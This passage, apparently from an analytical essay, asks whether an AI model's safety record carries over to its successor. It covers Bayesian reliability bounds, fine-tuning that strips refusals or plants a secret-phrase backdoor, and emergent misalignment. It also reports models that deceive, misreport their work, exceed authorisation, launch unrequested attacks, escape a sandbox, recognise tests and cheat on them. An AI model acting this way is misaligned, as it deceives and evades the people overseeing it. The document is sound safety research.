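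In this example, the worst prior before any runs puts the doubtful 10 percent on a system that always fails, which makes the expected failure rate just over 10 percent. A single clean run rules out such a system. After 1,000 clean runs, the worst prior instead puts the 10 percent on a failure rate of about 1.1 in 1,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the system would have about a one-in-three chance of passing all 1,000 runs. It puts the remaining 90 percent exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, because the assessor never claimed that the rate was any lower. The expected failure rate is then about 1.4 in 10,000.

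A thousand runs without an accident have therefore reduced the worst-case figure about 700-fold, even though the method makes worst-case assumptions about whatever the assessor did not specify.

### When the new system is thought to be better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended the method to the case that matters most here, in which a new system is about to replace one with a long record. They assumed that both systems do the same job in the same conditions, as when a nuclear plant replaces a safety system. Before testing begins, an assessor needs a belief about the old system, such as being 99 percent sure that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and a belief about the replacement, such as being 90 percent sure that it is no worse than the old system.

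The assessor's doubts about the two beliefs add up to at most 11 percent, so the probability that both are true is at least 89 percent. If both are true, the new system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. In the worst case, the other 11 percent goes to a new system that always fails. The worst-case expected failure rate is then 1 − (*c* − *α*)(1 − *p*ₐ), where *c* is the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, *α* is the doubt about the old system's limit, and *p*ₐ is that limit. The formula requires *c* to be larger than *α*. Here the rate is about 11 percent, roughly a hundred times the old system's limit, even though the assessor has strong confidence in both systems.

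Testing the new system soon improves matters:

| Clean runs of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 percent |
| 10 | 0.51 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.104 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.100 percent |

Ten clean runs remove most of the pessimism from the worst-case figure, but no number of further clean runs can bring it below 0.1 percent, the limit the assessor set for the old system. The assessor's two beliefs, that the new system is no worse than the old one and that the old one fails at most once in 1,000, would both be true if each system failed exactly once in 1,000. A worst-case calculation therefore never assumes that the new system is better than that.

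The same formula can use version A's record. After version A's billion clean conversations, the developer can be about 95 percent sure that its rate of harm is at most 3 in a billion. If the developer is also 99 percent sure that version B is no worse, the worst-case expected rate for version B is 6 percent before it has any conversations. After a million clean conversations with version B, that rate drops to about 26 in a billion. Without version A's record, the same million conversations would give an expected rate of about 1 in a million, so the old record lowers the estimate nearly 40-fold.

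That is a substantial benefit, but most of it depends on the developer being 99 percent sure that version B is no worse. At 50 percent, the same trial gives an estimate of about 330 in a billion, and the old record improves the estimate only threefold. Littlewood and colleagues offer 50 percent as a cautious figure for an ordinary bug fix, reasoning that programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. They knew of no case where anyone had quantified this kind of belief in practice. For version B, even 50 percent might be too high, because its tools give it ways to cause harm that version A never had.

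The minimum can disappear if the assessor has some reason to think the old system contains no faults. In one example, the assessor gives this a 50 percent chance, and the worst-case rate for the new system falls to about 4 in 100,000 after 10,000 clean runs and keeps falling with further runs. Engineers can sometimes argue that a small program with a narrow job has no faults, but it's hard to see how anyone could argue this for a model that will respond to whatever people type.

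Littlewood and colleagues prove that simply using the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The approach looks cautious because it gives the new system no credit for being better. In one of their examples, the old system has an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 and the new one completes 100,000 runs without failure. The simple approach gives the new system an expected failure rate of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000.

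The reason is that an improvement can make a fault harder to detect. If the old system was very bad, the new one could be better and still be mediocre. A mediocre system is more likely than a very bad one to get through a long test, so it takes more clean runs to rule out. The simple approach assumes that the successor to a very bad system is also very bad, so after clean runs it dismisses the possibility of a very bad predecessor too quickly.

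### When clean runs are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that each run is independent evidence. A billion conversations are unlikely to be independent, because many people ask the same things in nearly the same words, and a method of getting around a model's refusals may work for everyone who copies it. If version A's billion conversations came from ten million people, and each person's conversations tended to go well or badly together, the number of independent exposures would be closer to ten million. The bound would be 3 in 10 million per person.

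*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how a slight doubt that tests are independent affects an assessor's confidence in a system. The assessor wants to know whether the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that failures tend to follow failures and successes tend to follow successes. As the system passes more tests without failing, the assessor's worst-case confidence in it rises at first, then falls towards zero.

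A simplified example shows how more good news can lower confidence. Suppose there are three possibilities:

- The system is good, with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, and the tests are independent (65 percent).
- The system is bad, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the tests are independent (30 percent).
- The system is bad, but the tests are so alike that if it passes one it passes them all (5 percent).

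The first few thousand clean tests nearly rule out the possibility that the system is bad and the tests are independent, and confidence that the system is good rises from 65 percent to about 91 percent after 5,000 tests. But even a good system should fail about once in 20,000 independent tests, so a much longer clean run becomes unlikely, and the best explanation becomes that the tests can't expose the fault. Confidence falls to about 52 percent after 50,000 clean tests and to 8 percent after 100,000.

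Salako and Zhao give two reasons why tests might behave like this. The tests could be easier than real use, or faulty checking could miss failures. Because of the second possibility, a deployed model's spotless record can be evidence of poor monitoring, and a developer that has found no incidents of any kind in a billion conversations should question whether its monitoring can detect them.

Salako and Zhao studied tests whose outcomes may be correlated and found that, in some situations, an assessor should have more confidence in a system after seeing some failures than after seeing none. A failure followed by a success shows that one outcome does not determine the next and that the checks can catch a fault. But they also found that each additional failure usually means much more testing before an assessor can make the same claim, and that an assessor who starts with too little confidence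 in a system will eventually lose confidence however well it performs.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the lowest probability that a system will get through its next *m* uses without failure, given its past performance and an assessor's partial beliefs. They stress that a prior which is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another, so an assessor can't use the same cautious prior for every claim.

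Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that version B's rate of harm is at most 1 in 10 million, and version B then completes a million trial conversations without harm. Their formula gives a probability of at least 88 percent that the next million will also be harmless, compared with 50 percent for someone who started with no opinion. For the next ten million, that minimum drops to 34 percent. The trial could therefore justify another million conversations with version B, but not releasing it to everyone who now uses version A.

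## How further training changes a model's safety

The worst-case estimate for version B depended mostly on how confident the developer was that B is no worse than A. That confidence has to come from premise 3, that the two versions are alike in whatever drives the risk. They share a pre-training run, so premise 3 depends on how different later training could have made them. Researchers can study this directly by measuring a model's behaviour, training it a little more and measuring again.

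### How easily refusals weaken

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) examines how fine-tuning changed the safety of two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both developers had trained their models to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the developers prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on different sets of data and repeated the test. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

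| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient character, with no harmful content | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
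| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

The first three rows show what an attacker could do with permission to fine-tune a model. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. A developer updating its own model would not use such material, so training on Alpaca or Dolly is closer to what might have happened between version A and version B. During its year, version A had about a thousand conversations about growing a dangerous pathogen. A thousand harmful requests would get 55 answers with the worst score at GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate before the Alpaca training, and 318 at its rate afterwards, even though its pre-training was the same.

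A developer could fairly object that most of the safe behaviour survived training on Alpaca, since about two thirds of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and five sixths of Llama's stayed below the worst score. Developers also mix safety examples into their own training. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst score fell from 31.8 to 19.7 percent. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1 percent, no closer to the original 5.5.

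Training on harmless data weakened both models' safety most on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. A developer that rechecked version B's refusals on one topic would therefore learn little about the others.

Ten examples can't have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the answers to hundreds of unrelated harmful requests, so most of the relevant knowledge must have been in its weights already. The new training made the model stop withholding it. If version A never gave out dangerous information, that may show only that its refusals and filters worked. Further training could have weakened the refusals in version B.

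### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Weakened refusals matter only when a user asks for something harmful. Betley and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint, and later in a journal article, that further training can also make a model misbehave towards users who ask for nothing harmful. They trained models on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend.

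The content of the data seems to matter more than the extra training itself. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmless variants of the same data did not produce comparable misalignment. That is reassuring for a developer whose updates contain only good data. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that some problems, including made-up facts, increased with any fine-tuning, whether the data was good or bad. To isolate the effect of the bad data, the researchers had to subtract the scores of a model trained on secure code.

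In the same study, as training on bad data went on, flaws in the model's code rose above the normal level slightly before its general behaviour got worse. Such flaws might give developers an early warning, though a developer that tested only general behaviour would have missed them.

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model learns to play a bad character, because such a character would write flawed code and also give hostile advice. If every case worked this way, developers could look for one internal pattern in each new version and remove it. Soligo and colleagues proposed such a pattern, a shared direction in the model's activations (the internal signals it produces while processing text).

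*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested that idea on two versions of an open model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. The two versions misbehaved in similar ways. Removing the medical version's own misalignment direction reduced its misbehaviour, as expected, but removing the direction found in the code version made the medical version worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a repair that worked on version A will work on version B, even if both show the same fault.

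### Faults that remain after repair

Several studies have tested whether good data can undo the damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, reports realigning a misaligned model by training it on secure code. Other experiments seemed to show that very little good data was enough. If so, developers could fix a bad update quickly.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on the speed of such repairs. Its researchers also saw misbehaviour vanish at first after a few good examples, but a difference in length between the good and bad examples explained most of the effect. Once they evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Repair was still possible, but the earlier experiments had made it look easier and more permanent than it was.

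Further training can also fix a model's behavior only in the situations the developer tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code until it became misaligned, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training data, it still showed substantial misalignment on two of the eight test questions. They found the same pattern in another developer's model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

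Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone could create such a hidden fault on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo so that it gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 percent of their test instructions, but to 63.3 percent when the instructions included a secret phrase. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would have found the model nearly as safe as the original.

Attempts to prevent misalignment during training have had mixed results. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes to selected internal features while the model trains on bad data. The penalty kept misalignment low during one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with further training. A developer that tested the model after the first pass would have recorded a success that no longer applied to the later version.

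### Two updates at OpenAI

These experiments mostly used data that researchers had chosen to cause problems, whereas developers choose data to improve a model and test the result before release. Two of OpenAI's updates show how well that can work.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the harm and started restoring the previous version the next day.

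The update had gone through several kinds of check:

- Tests of the model's answers on fixed sets of questions generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy.

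OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good numbers, and it went with the numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial tested the new version itself, which normally gives better evidence than a predecessor's record. It failed to catch the sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' preference for agreeable answers could therefore distort both the model and the evidence about it. A longer trial with the same measure would have made OpenAI more confident without revealing the problem.

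The older version's record was still useful because OpenAI could return to a model it knew. The company also promised to treat deception, unreliability and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them perfectly.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra planned for October, after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which press reports did not name.

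Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between safety and other qualities. One could arise here because a model that persists through obstacles may also persist when the obstacle is a missing permission.

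OpenAI compared the new model's test results with those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and found a decline. If it had relied on Astra's record instead of running the tests again, it would have missed the problem. Outsiders can't judge how large the decline was because the reports give no scores.

### Opposite results for the same two models

The result of comparing two versions can also depend on who runs the test and what they test. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, both compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got opposite results.

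Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes AISI's comparison of three OpenAI models. AISI ran the models in a simulation and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. It counted how often each model completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.5 did so in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 percent.

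GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes took that as approval. AISI warned that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation, so these rates are not forecasts of behaviour in real use.

By contrast, OpenAI concluded in its safety report for GPT-6 Astra that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. One of its tests simulated more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, one kind of warning became more common in that test because GPT-6 Astra searched for login credentials more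 often.

Both results can be correct, because the tests covered different work. In OpenAI's simulation, about 0.06 percent of GPT-6 Astra's tasks drew serious flags, compared with 0.13 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a customer's tasks were a mixture of the two kinds, and a serious flag and a completed attack were equally bad, GPT-6 Astra would be the riskier model once more than about 3 in 1,000 tasks resembled AISI's test. This calculation overstates the risk from tasks like AISI's in one way, because the filters would normally be on, but understates it in another, because an actual attack would usually be worse than a flag. With either correction, which version is safer would still depend on a small share of the work.

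Some of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 percent may reflect greater ability, because an attack counts as complete only if the model is able to finish it. AISI also tested these models on a simulated company network with strong defences, again with safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned activity more often in general, so greater ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

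OpenAI also changed the mix of pre-training data for GPT-6 Astra, so the model was more than a lightly retrained GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about small updates, but good evidence about the larger changes developers often make when they present a new model as the successor to an old one.

### What tends to carry over

In November 2026, OpenAI released the next model in the same line, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was a smaller step and looked steadier. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that involve using tools to carry out tasks. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, because it covers many properties of two successive public versions.

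There were important exceptions, though. GPT-6.2 Astra more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work. It was also less resistant at first to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, so OpenAI adjusted how it handled high-risk requests. And it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the similar scores less reassuring. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading for this reason and takes similar scores as a sign that safety has worsened. That may be too pessimistic, but a developer can't rule it out with the same evaluations.

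A model's abilities seem more likely than its restraint to carry over to the next version. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved AISI's simulated network in every completed run, and that the typical time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. Developers train each version to be at least as capable as the last, so an ability in one version will usually be present in the next. Further training may also bring back a dangerous ability that developers have removed. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data of open protein models was effective, but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning.

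Weaknesses can also persist while safeguards improve. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets around a model's safety rules in general. AISI's testers needed minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in a later generation. Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but adds that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable in some way. In July 2026, AISI published similar findings about cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Every model it had checked for cheating attempted it.

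Traces of a model's earlier state can also survive further training without showing up in ordinary scores. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' activations on a set of questions before training them on narrow, bad data. Average behaviour usually changed afterwards, but the earlier activations could still predict fine differences in how well aligned the later answers were. Someone who had examined version A's activations might therefore be able to predict where version B would go wrong, even if they couldn't do so from a count of A's past incidents.

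These findings suggest that a model's safety record is better evidence of faults in the next version than of good behaviour. It is reasonable to expect a fault in version A to persist in version B until a test shows otherwise. There is less reason to expect good behaviour to persist, because it depends on many habits and new training has to disturb only one of them. OpenAI acts on the expectation that faults persist when it retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Help Net Security reports that AISI also found past incidents valuable for assessing a new model, but called it an urgent open question how to spot failures that no earlier model had shown.

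### Small changes with large effects

If small training changes reliably caused small safety changes, a developer could still reasonably argue that version B needs little new evidence because the extra training was slight.

Training settings can change how much safety a model loses, even when the data stays the same. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on their ten examples of an obedient character, the rate of harmful answers rose to 7.3 percent after three passes through the data, 49.1 percent after five and 87.3 percent after ten. With the Alpaca dataset, more aggressive training settings generally weakened Llama's refusals more, but extra passes did not always do so. The effect of adding data also varied by model. Training on a hundred harmful examples instead of ten did much more damage to Llama's refusals, but hardly any more to GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

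When datasets differ in content, their size is a poor guide to how much they will change a model's safety. Ten harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals far more than a full pass through Alpaca, which is thousands of times larger. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* shows that equal amounts of the same bad data can also have very different effects. Training on one 5 percent of the bad examples led to misaligned answers up to 60 percent of the time, while training on another 5 percent led to only 20 percent. Removing a fifth of the bad examples lowered the rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

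Even the format of the training data can affect a model's safety. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that misalignment dropped sharply when requests for advice were rewritten as coding tasks, and also when coding tasks were rewritten as requests for advice, although the content stayed the same. A reviewer who looked only at what the examples taught would not have predicted either drop.

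*An Emergent Mirage* tracked how training altered a model's weights and internal representations, but found no measure that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin. The representations drifted back and forth in much the same way whether the model was getting better or worse.

A rule that uses the amount of computing to decide whether a modified model counts as new could miss such a change, since training on ten examples takes almost none. It would be better to decide based on exactly what changed, but even knowing that may not be enough. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had tested its planned improvements separately. Each had looked beneficial, and OpenAI expected the combined update to be fairly subtle.

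## How tools, scaffolding and new uses change the risk

A model's safety record can stop being good evidence even if the model is never retrained. Suppose the developer had connected version A to a web browser, a code runner and its users' accounts instead of making version B. The weights would be the same ones that served a billion harmless conversations, but the model could not act on anything in those conversations. Premise 4, that people will use the new model in conditions similar to the old ones, would therefore be false. Engineers met this problem before general-purpose AI models existed, when the Ariane 5 rocket and the Therac-25 radiation machine failed with software reused from earlier machines, where it had seemed safe.

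### How the mix of uses sets the overall rate

An operational profile lists a system's uses and the share of each. If the first use makes up a share *w*₁ of all sessions and causes harm at a rate *r*₁, and so on for the others, then:

overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose a model causes serious harm once in a billion chat sessions and once in a million sessions of agent work, in which it uses tools to carry out a task. These rates are invented, but a thousandfold gap is easy to reach. If each action in a task were as risky as a whole chat, a task with a thousand actions would be about a thousand times as risky as a chat.

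| Share of agent work | Harms per billion sessions from chat | Harms per billion sessions from agent work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 20 percent | 0.8 | 200 | 201 |

When agent work grows from 1 to 20 percent of sessions, the overall rate rises about 18-fold. Customers can move from chat to agent work without any decision by the developer.

A clean record is just as sensitive to the mix of uses. Suppose a billion sessions pass without harm, and 1 percent of them are agent work. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a billion on the overall rate of harm, but the record doesn't show how any remaining risk divides between agent work and other uses. In the worst case, all of it comes from the 10 million agent sessions, at a rate of 3 in 10 million. If agent work then grows to 20 percent of sessions, the limit on the overall rate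 rises to 60 in a billion. In general, the limit rises by the same factor as the share of the fastest-growing use.

Counting sessions also ignores how long they last. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one case it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to post a result publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so a thousand-step task could be riskier than a thousand separate steps. Because the model was new, we can't tell how much of its misbehavior came from longer sessions and how much from new training. OpenAI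 concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real sessions.

### The same weights with different scaffolding

New scaffolding can change what a model can do as much as a new version might. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player isn't told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7 percent with the standard harness (another name for scaffolding) and 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter". In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

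Those two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. With both at the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8 and 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter still scored 96.7 percent with the reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above the standard harness at its maximum. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gain for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when the company's own harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations.

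These scores measure skill at puzzle games, not harm, and a better score doesn't mean a model is proportionally more dangerous. But many safety arguments depend on a model being unable to do something, such as complete a cyberattack. If a model's record comes from use with a weak harness, the model may have had that ability without showing it.

People also compare models without checking the scaffolding. TNW reports that press coverage, including its own, widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for Sol. People can make the same mistake when they compare two models' safety records.

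Even a full list of the tools a developer has connected to a model may understate what the model can use. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, which let it run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game, including planners and search programs.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Several studies have compared how the same models respond to harmful requests with and without tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents. In one condition, the model was an ordinary chatbot. In another, it could see the relevant tools but was told to answer in plain English. In a third, it was told to carry out the request. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the two models that changed most and the two that changed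 least did not refuse.

| Model | Chat | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | 44.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 18.9% | 70.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.2% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.5% | 12.9% | 22.0% |

gpt-oss-20b refused almost every harmful request in chat and about four in five with tools. The share it failed to refuse, which is what matters for estimating risk, rose about a hundredfold. All eight models refused less often as soon as they could see the tools. Their internal signals still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but the signal had to be stronger before they refused when tools were present.

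Some of the gap may come from how the study was run. The wording differed slightly between conditions. The researchers used an AI judge to score the chats but searched for specific tool calls to score the actions, and they switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat, and measured how often the matching request led to an unsafe action once the model had tools. The tools included one for wire transfers and one for changing a student's grade, and the researchers fixed in advance which calls counted as unsafe. Across five open-weight models, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 10 percent for Command R 7B to 52 percent for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests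 and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Larger commercial models have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models in six fields, including finance, law and human resources, mostly with requests designed to get round the models' rules. Sometimes a model refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 79 percent of the cases where it refused in words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 7 percent. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Kumar and colleagues with a browser agent built on GPT-4o. After people rewrote the prompts, the agent attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat. *The A-R Behavioral Space* (2026) found mismatches between words and actions in several models, particularly when the scaffolding made them plan or reflect,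 but none in deepseek-chat.

A customer's system prompt can affect a model's safety as much as the tools the customer gives it. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73 percent of runs when the prompt included a safety reminder, 31 percent with a neutral prompt and 16 percent when the prompt encouraged tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided them in 80 percent of runs with the neutral prompt, but mainly because it made no tool calls at all in 74 percent of runs. When the six models tested did use tools, they stayed within the rules only 11 to 24 percent of the time. A model whose record is clean because it rarely acts may break more rules when scaffolding makes it act more often.

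The effect is smaller when the tools are harmless. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests about images, with or without tools for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. With tools, the models failed to refuse 5.7 percentage points more often on average. The failure rate rose from 14.6 to 16.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8 to 25.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image raised the failure rate about as much as a real one, so the cause seems to be the use of tools rather than the information they provide. Takehi and colleagues suspect that the tool results obscure the original request. Repeating the request just before the final answer made every model refuse more often.

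*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general effect of scaffolding on safety. Gringras registered the plan in advance, tested six leading models on bias, flattery, truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests, and scored 60,112 answers. Two common kinds of scaffolding each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin he had chosen to count as no real difference. A third kind, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points. Part of that drop may be due to the test format, because the splitting removed the multiple-choice options from most of the copies' questions.

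Gringras's results are compatible with the others, because his tests gave the models no opportunity to take a dangerous action. Scaffolding that only reorganises a model's thinking may do little harm on average, while tools that can transfer money or read medical records do more harm. But models varied widely around that average, so a developer can't assume its own model will be close to it. On the same questions about flattery, the splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6's score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4's 18.8 points better.

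These studies show that changing a model's tools can change how often it agrees to help with something harmful, by anywhere from a few percent to about a hundredfold. None of them measured serious harm in real use, and the thousandfold gap between chat and agent work in the example above is still an assumption.

### Records earned under safeguards

Filters, monitoring and restricted access are conditions of use too, so a record earned with them may not hold for a deployment without them. Suppose version A's filter blocked 99 of every 100 answers that would have led to a serious harm. The clean year limits the rate of serious harm to 3 in a billion with the filter on, but given the same record, the rate could be as high as 300 in a billion with the filter off.

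Cartagena and Teixeira measured this difference by running tests with and without software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. With a neutral prompt, the software reduced the share of runs that exposed personal data by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31 for GLM-4.7, with the other four models in between. But the models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it, though the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the leaks would have attributed the improvement to the models rather than the software.

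In one run, the prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. The model recognised the trick in its written reasoning, but concluded that it could use the tools and rely on the access controls to block anything that wasn't allowed. It then tried to read four sets of live credentials. The software blocked these calls, which would have succeeded without it.

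A developer's safety record is more informative if it counts blocked attempts as well as harms, because the attempts give some idea of what would happen without the safeguard. The record also needs to show which safeguards were on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested without those safeguards, the 48 percent is a poor forecast for the public product. A reader would also need to know whether GPT-6 Astra ran without its safeguards to judge how much of the improvement came from the new model.

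Restricted access changes who the users are. A few hundred vetted businesses may include nobody who wants to attack a power grid. If so, their use never exposes the model to that risk, however many sessions they run, so their safety record can't support opening the model to the public.

Releasing the weights for download removes the filters, the monitoring and the vetting, because they depend on the developer's servers. Trained refusals stay in the weights, but Qi and colleagues showed that users can remove them cheaply. OpenAI was able to return everyone to an earlier version of GPT-4o, but a developer can't do this after releasing the weights, because nobody can recall copies from other people's computers.

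A record from a hosted service still has some value after a company releases a model's weights. Most people who download a model probably don't intend to misuse it, and the record gives some idea of its ordinary mistakes, provided that the service's filters weren't catching them. Testing the weights without outside safeguards, and again after someone has tried to train the refusals away, would give better evidence about deliberate misuse. The European Commission's Code calls for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the company releases the model, and it treats withholding the weights at first as a safeguard.

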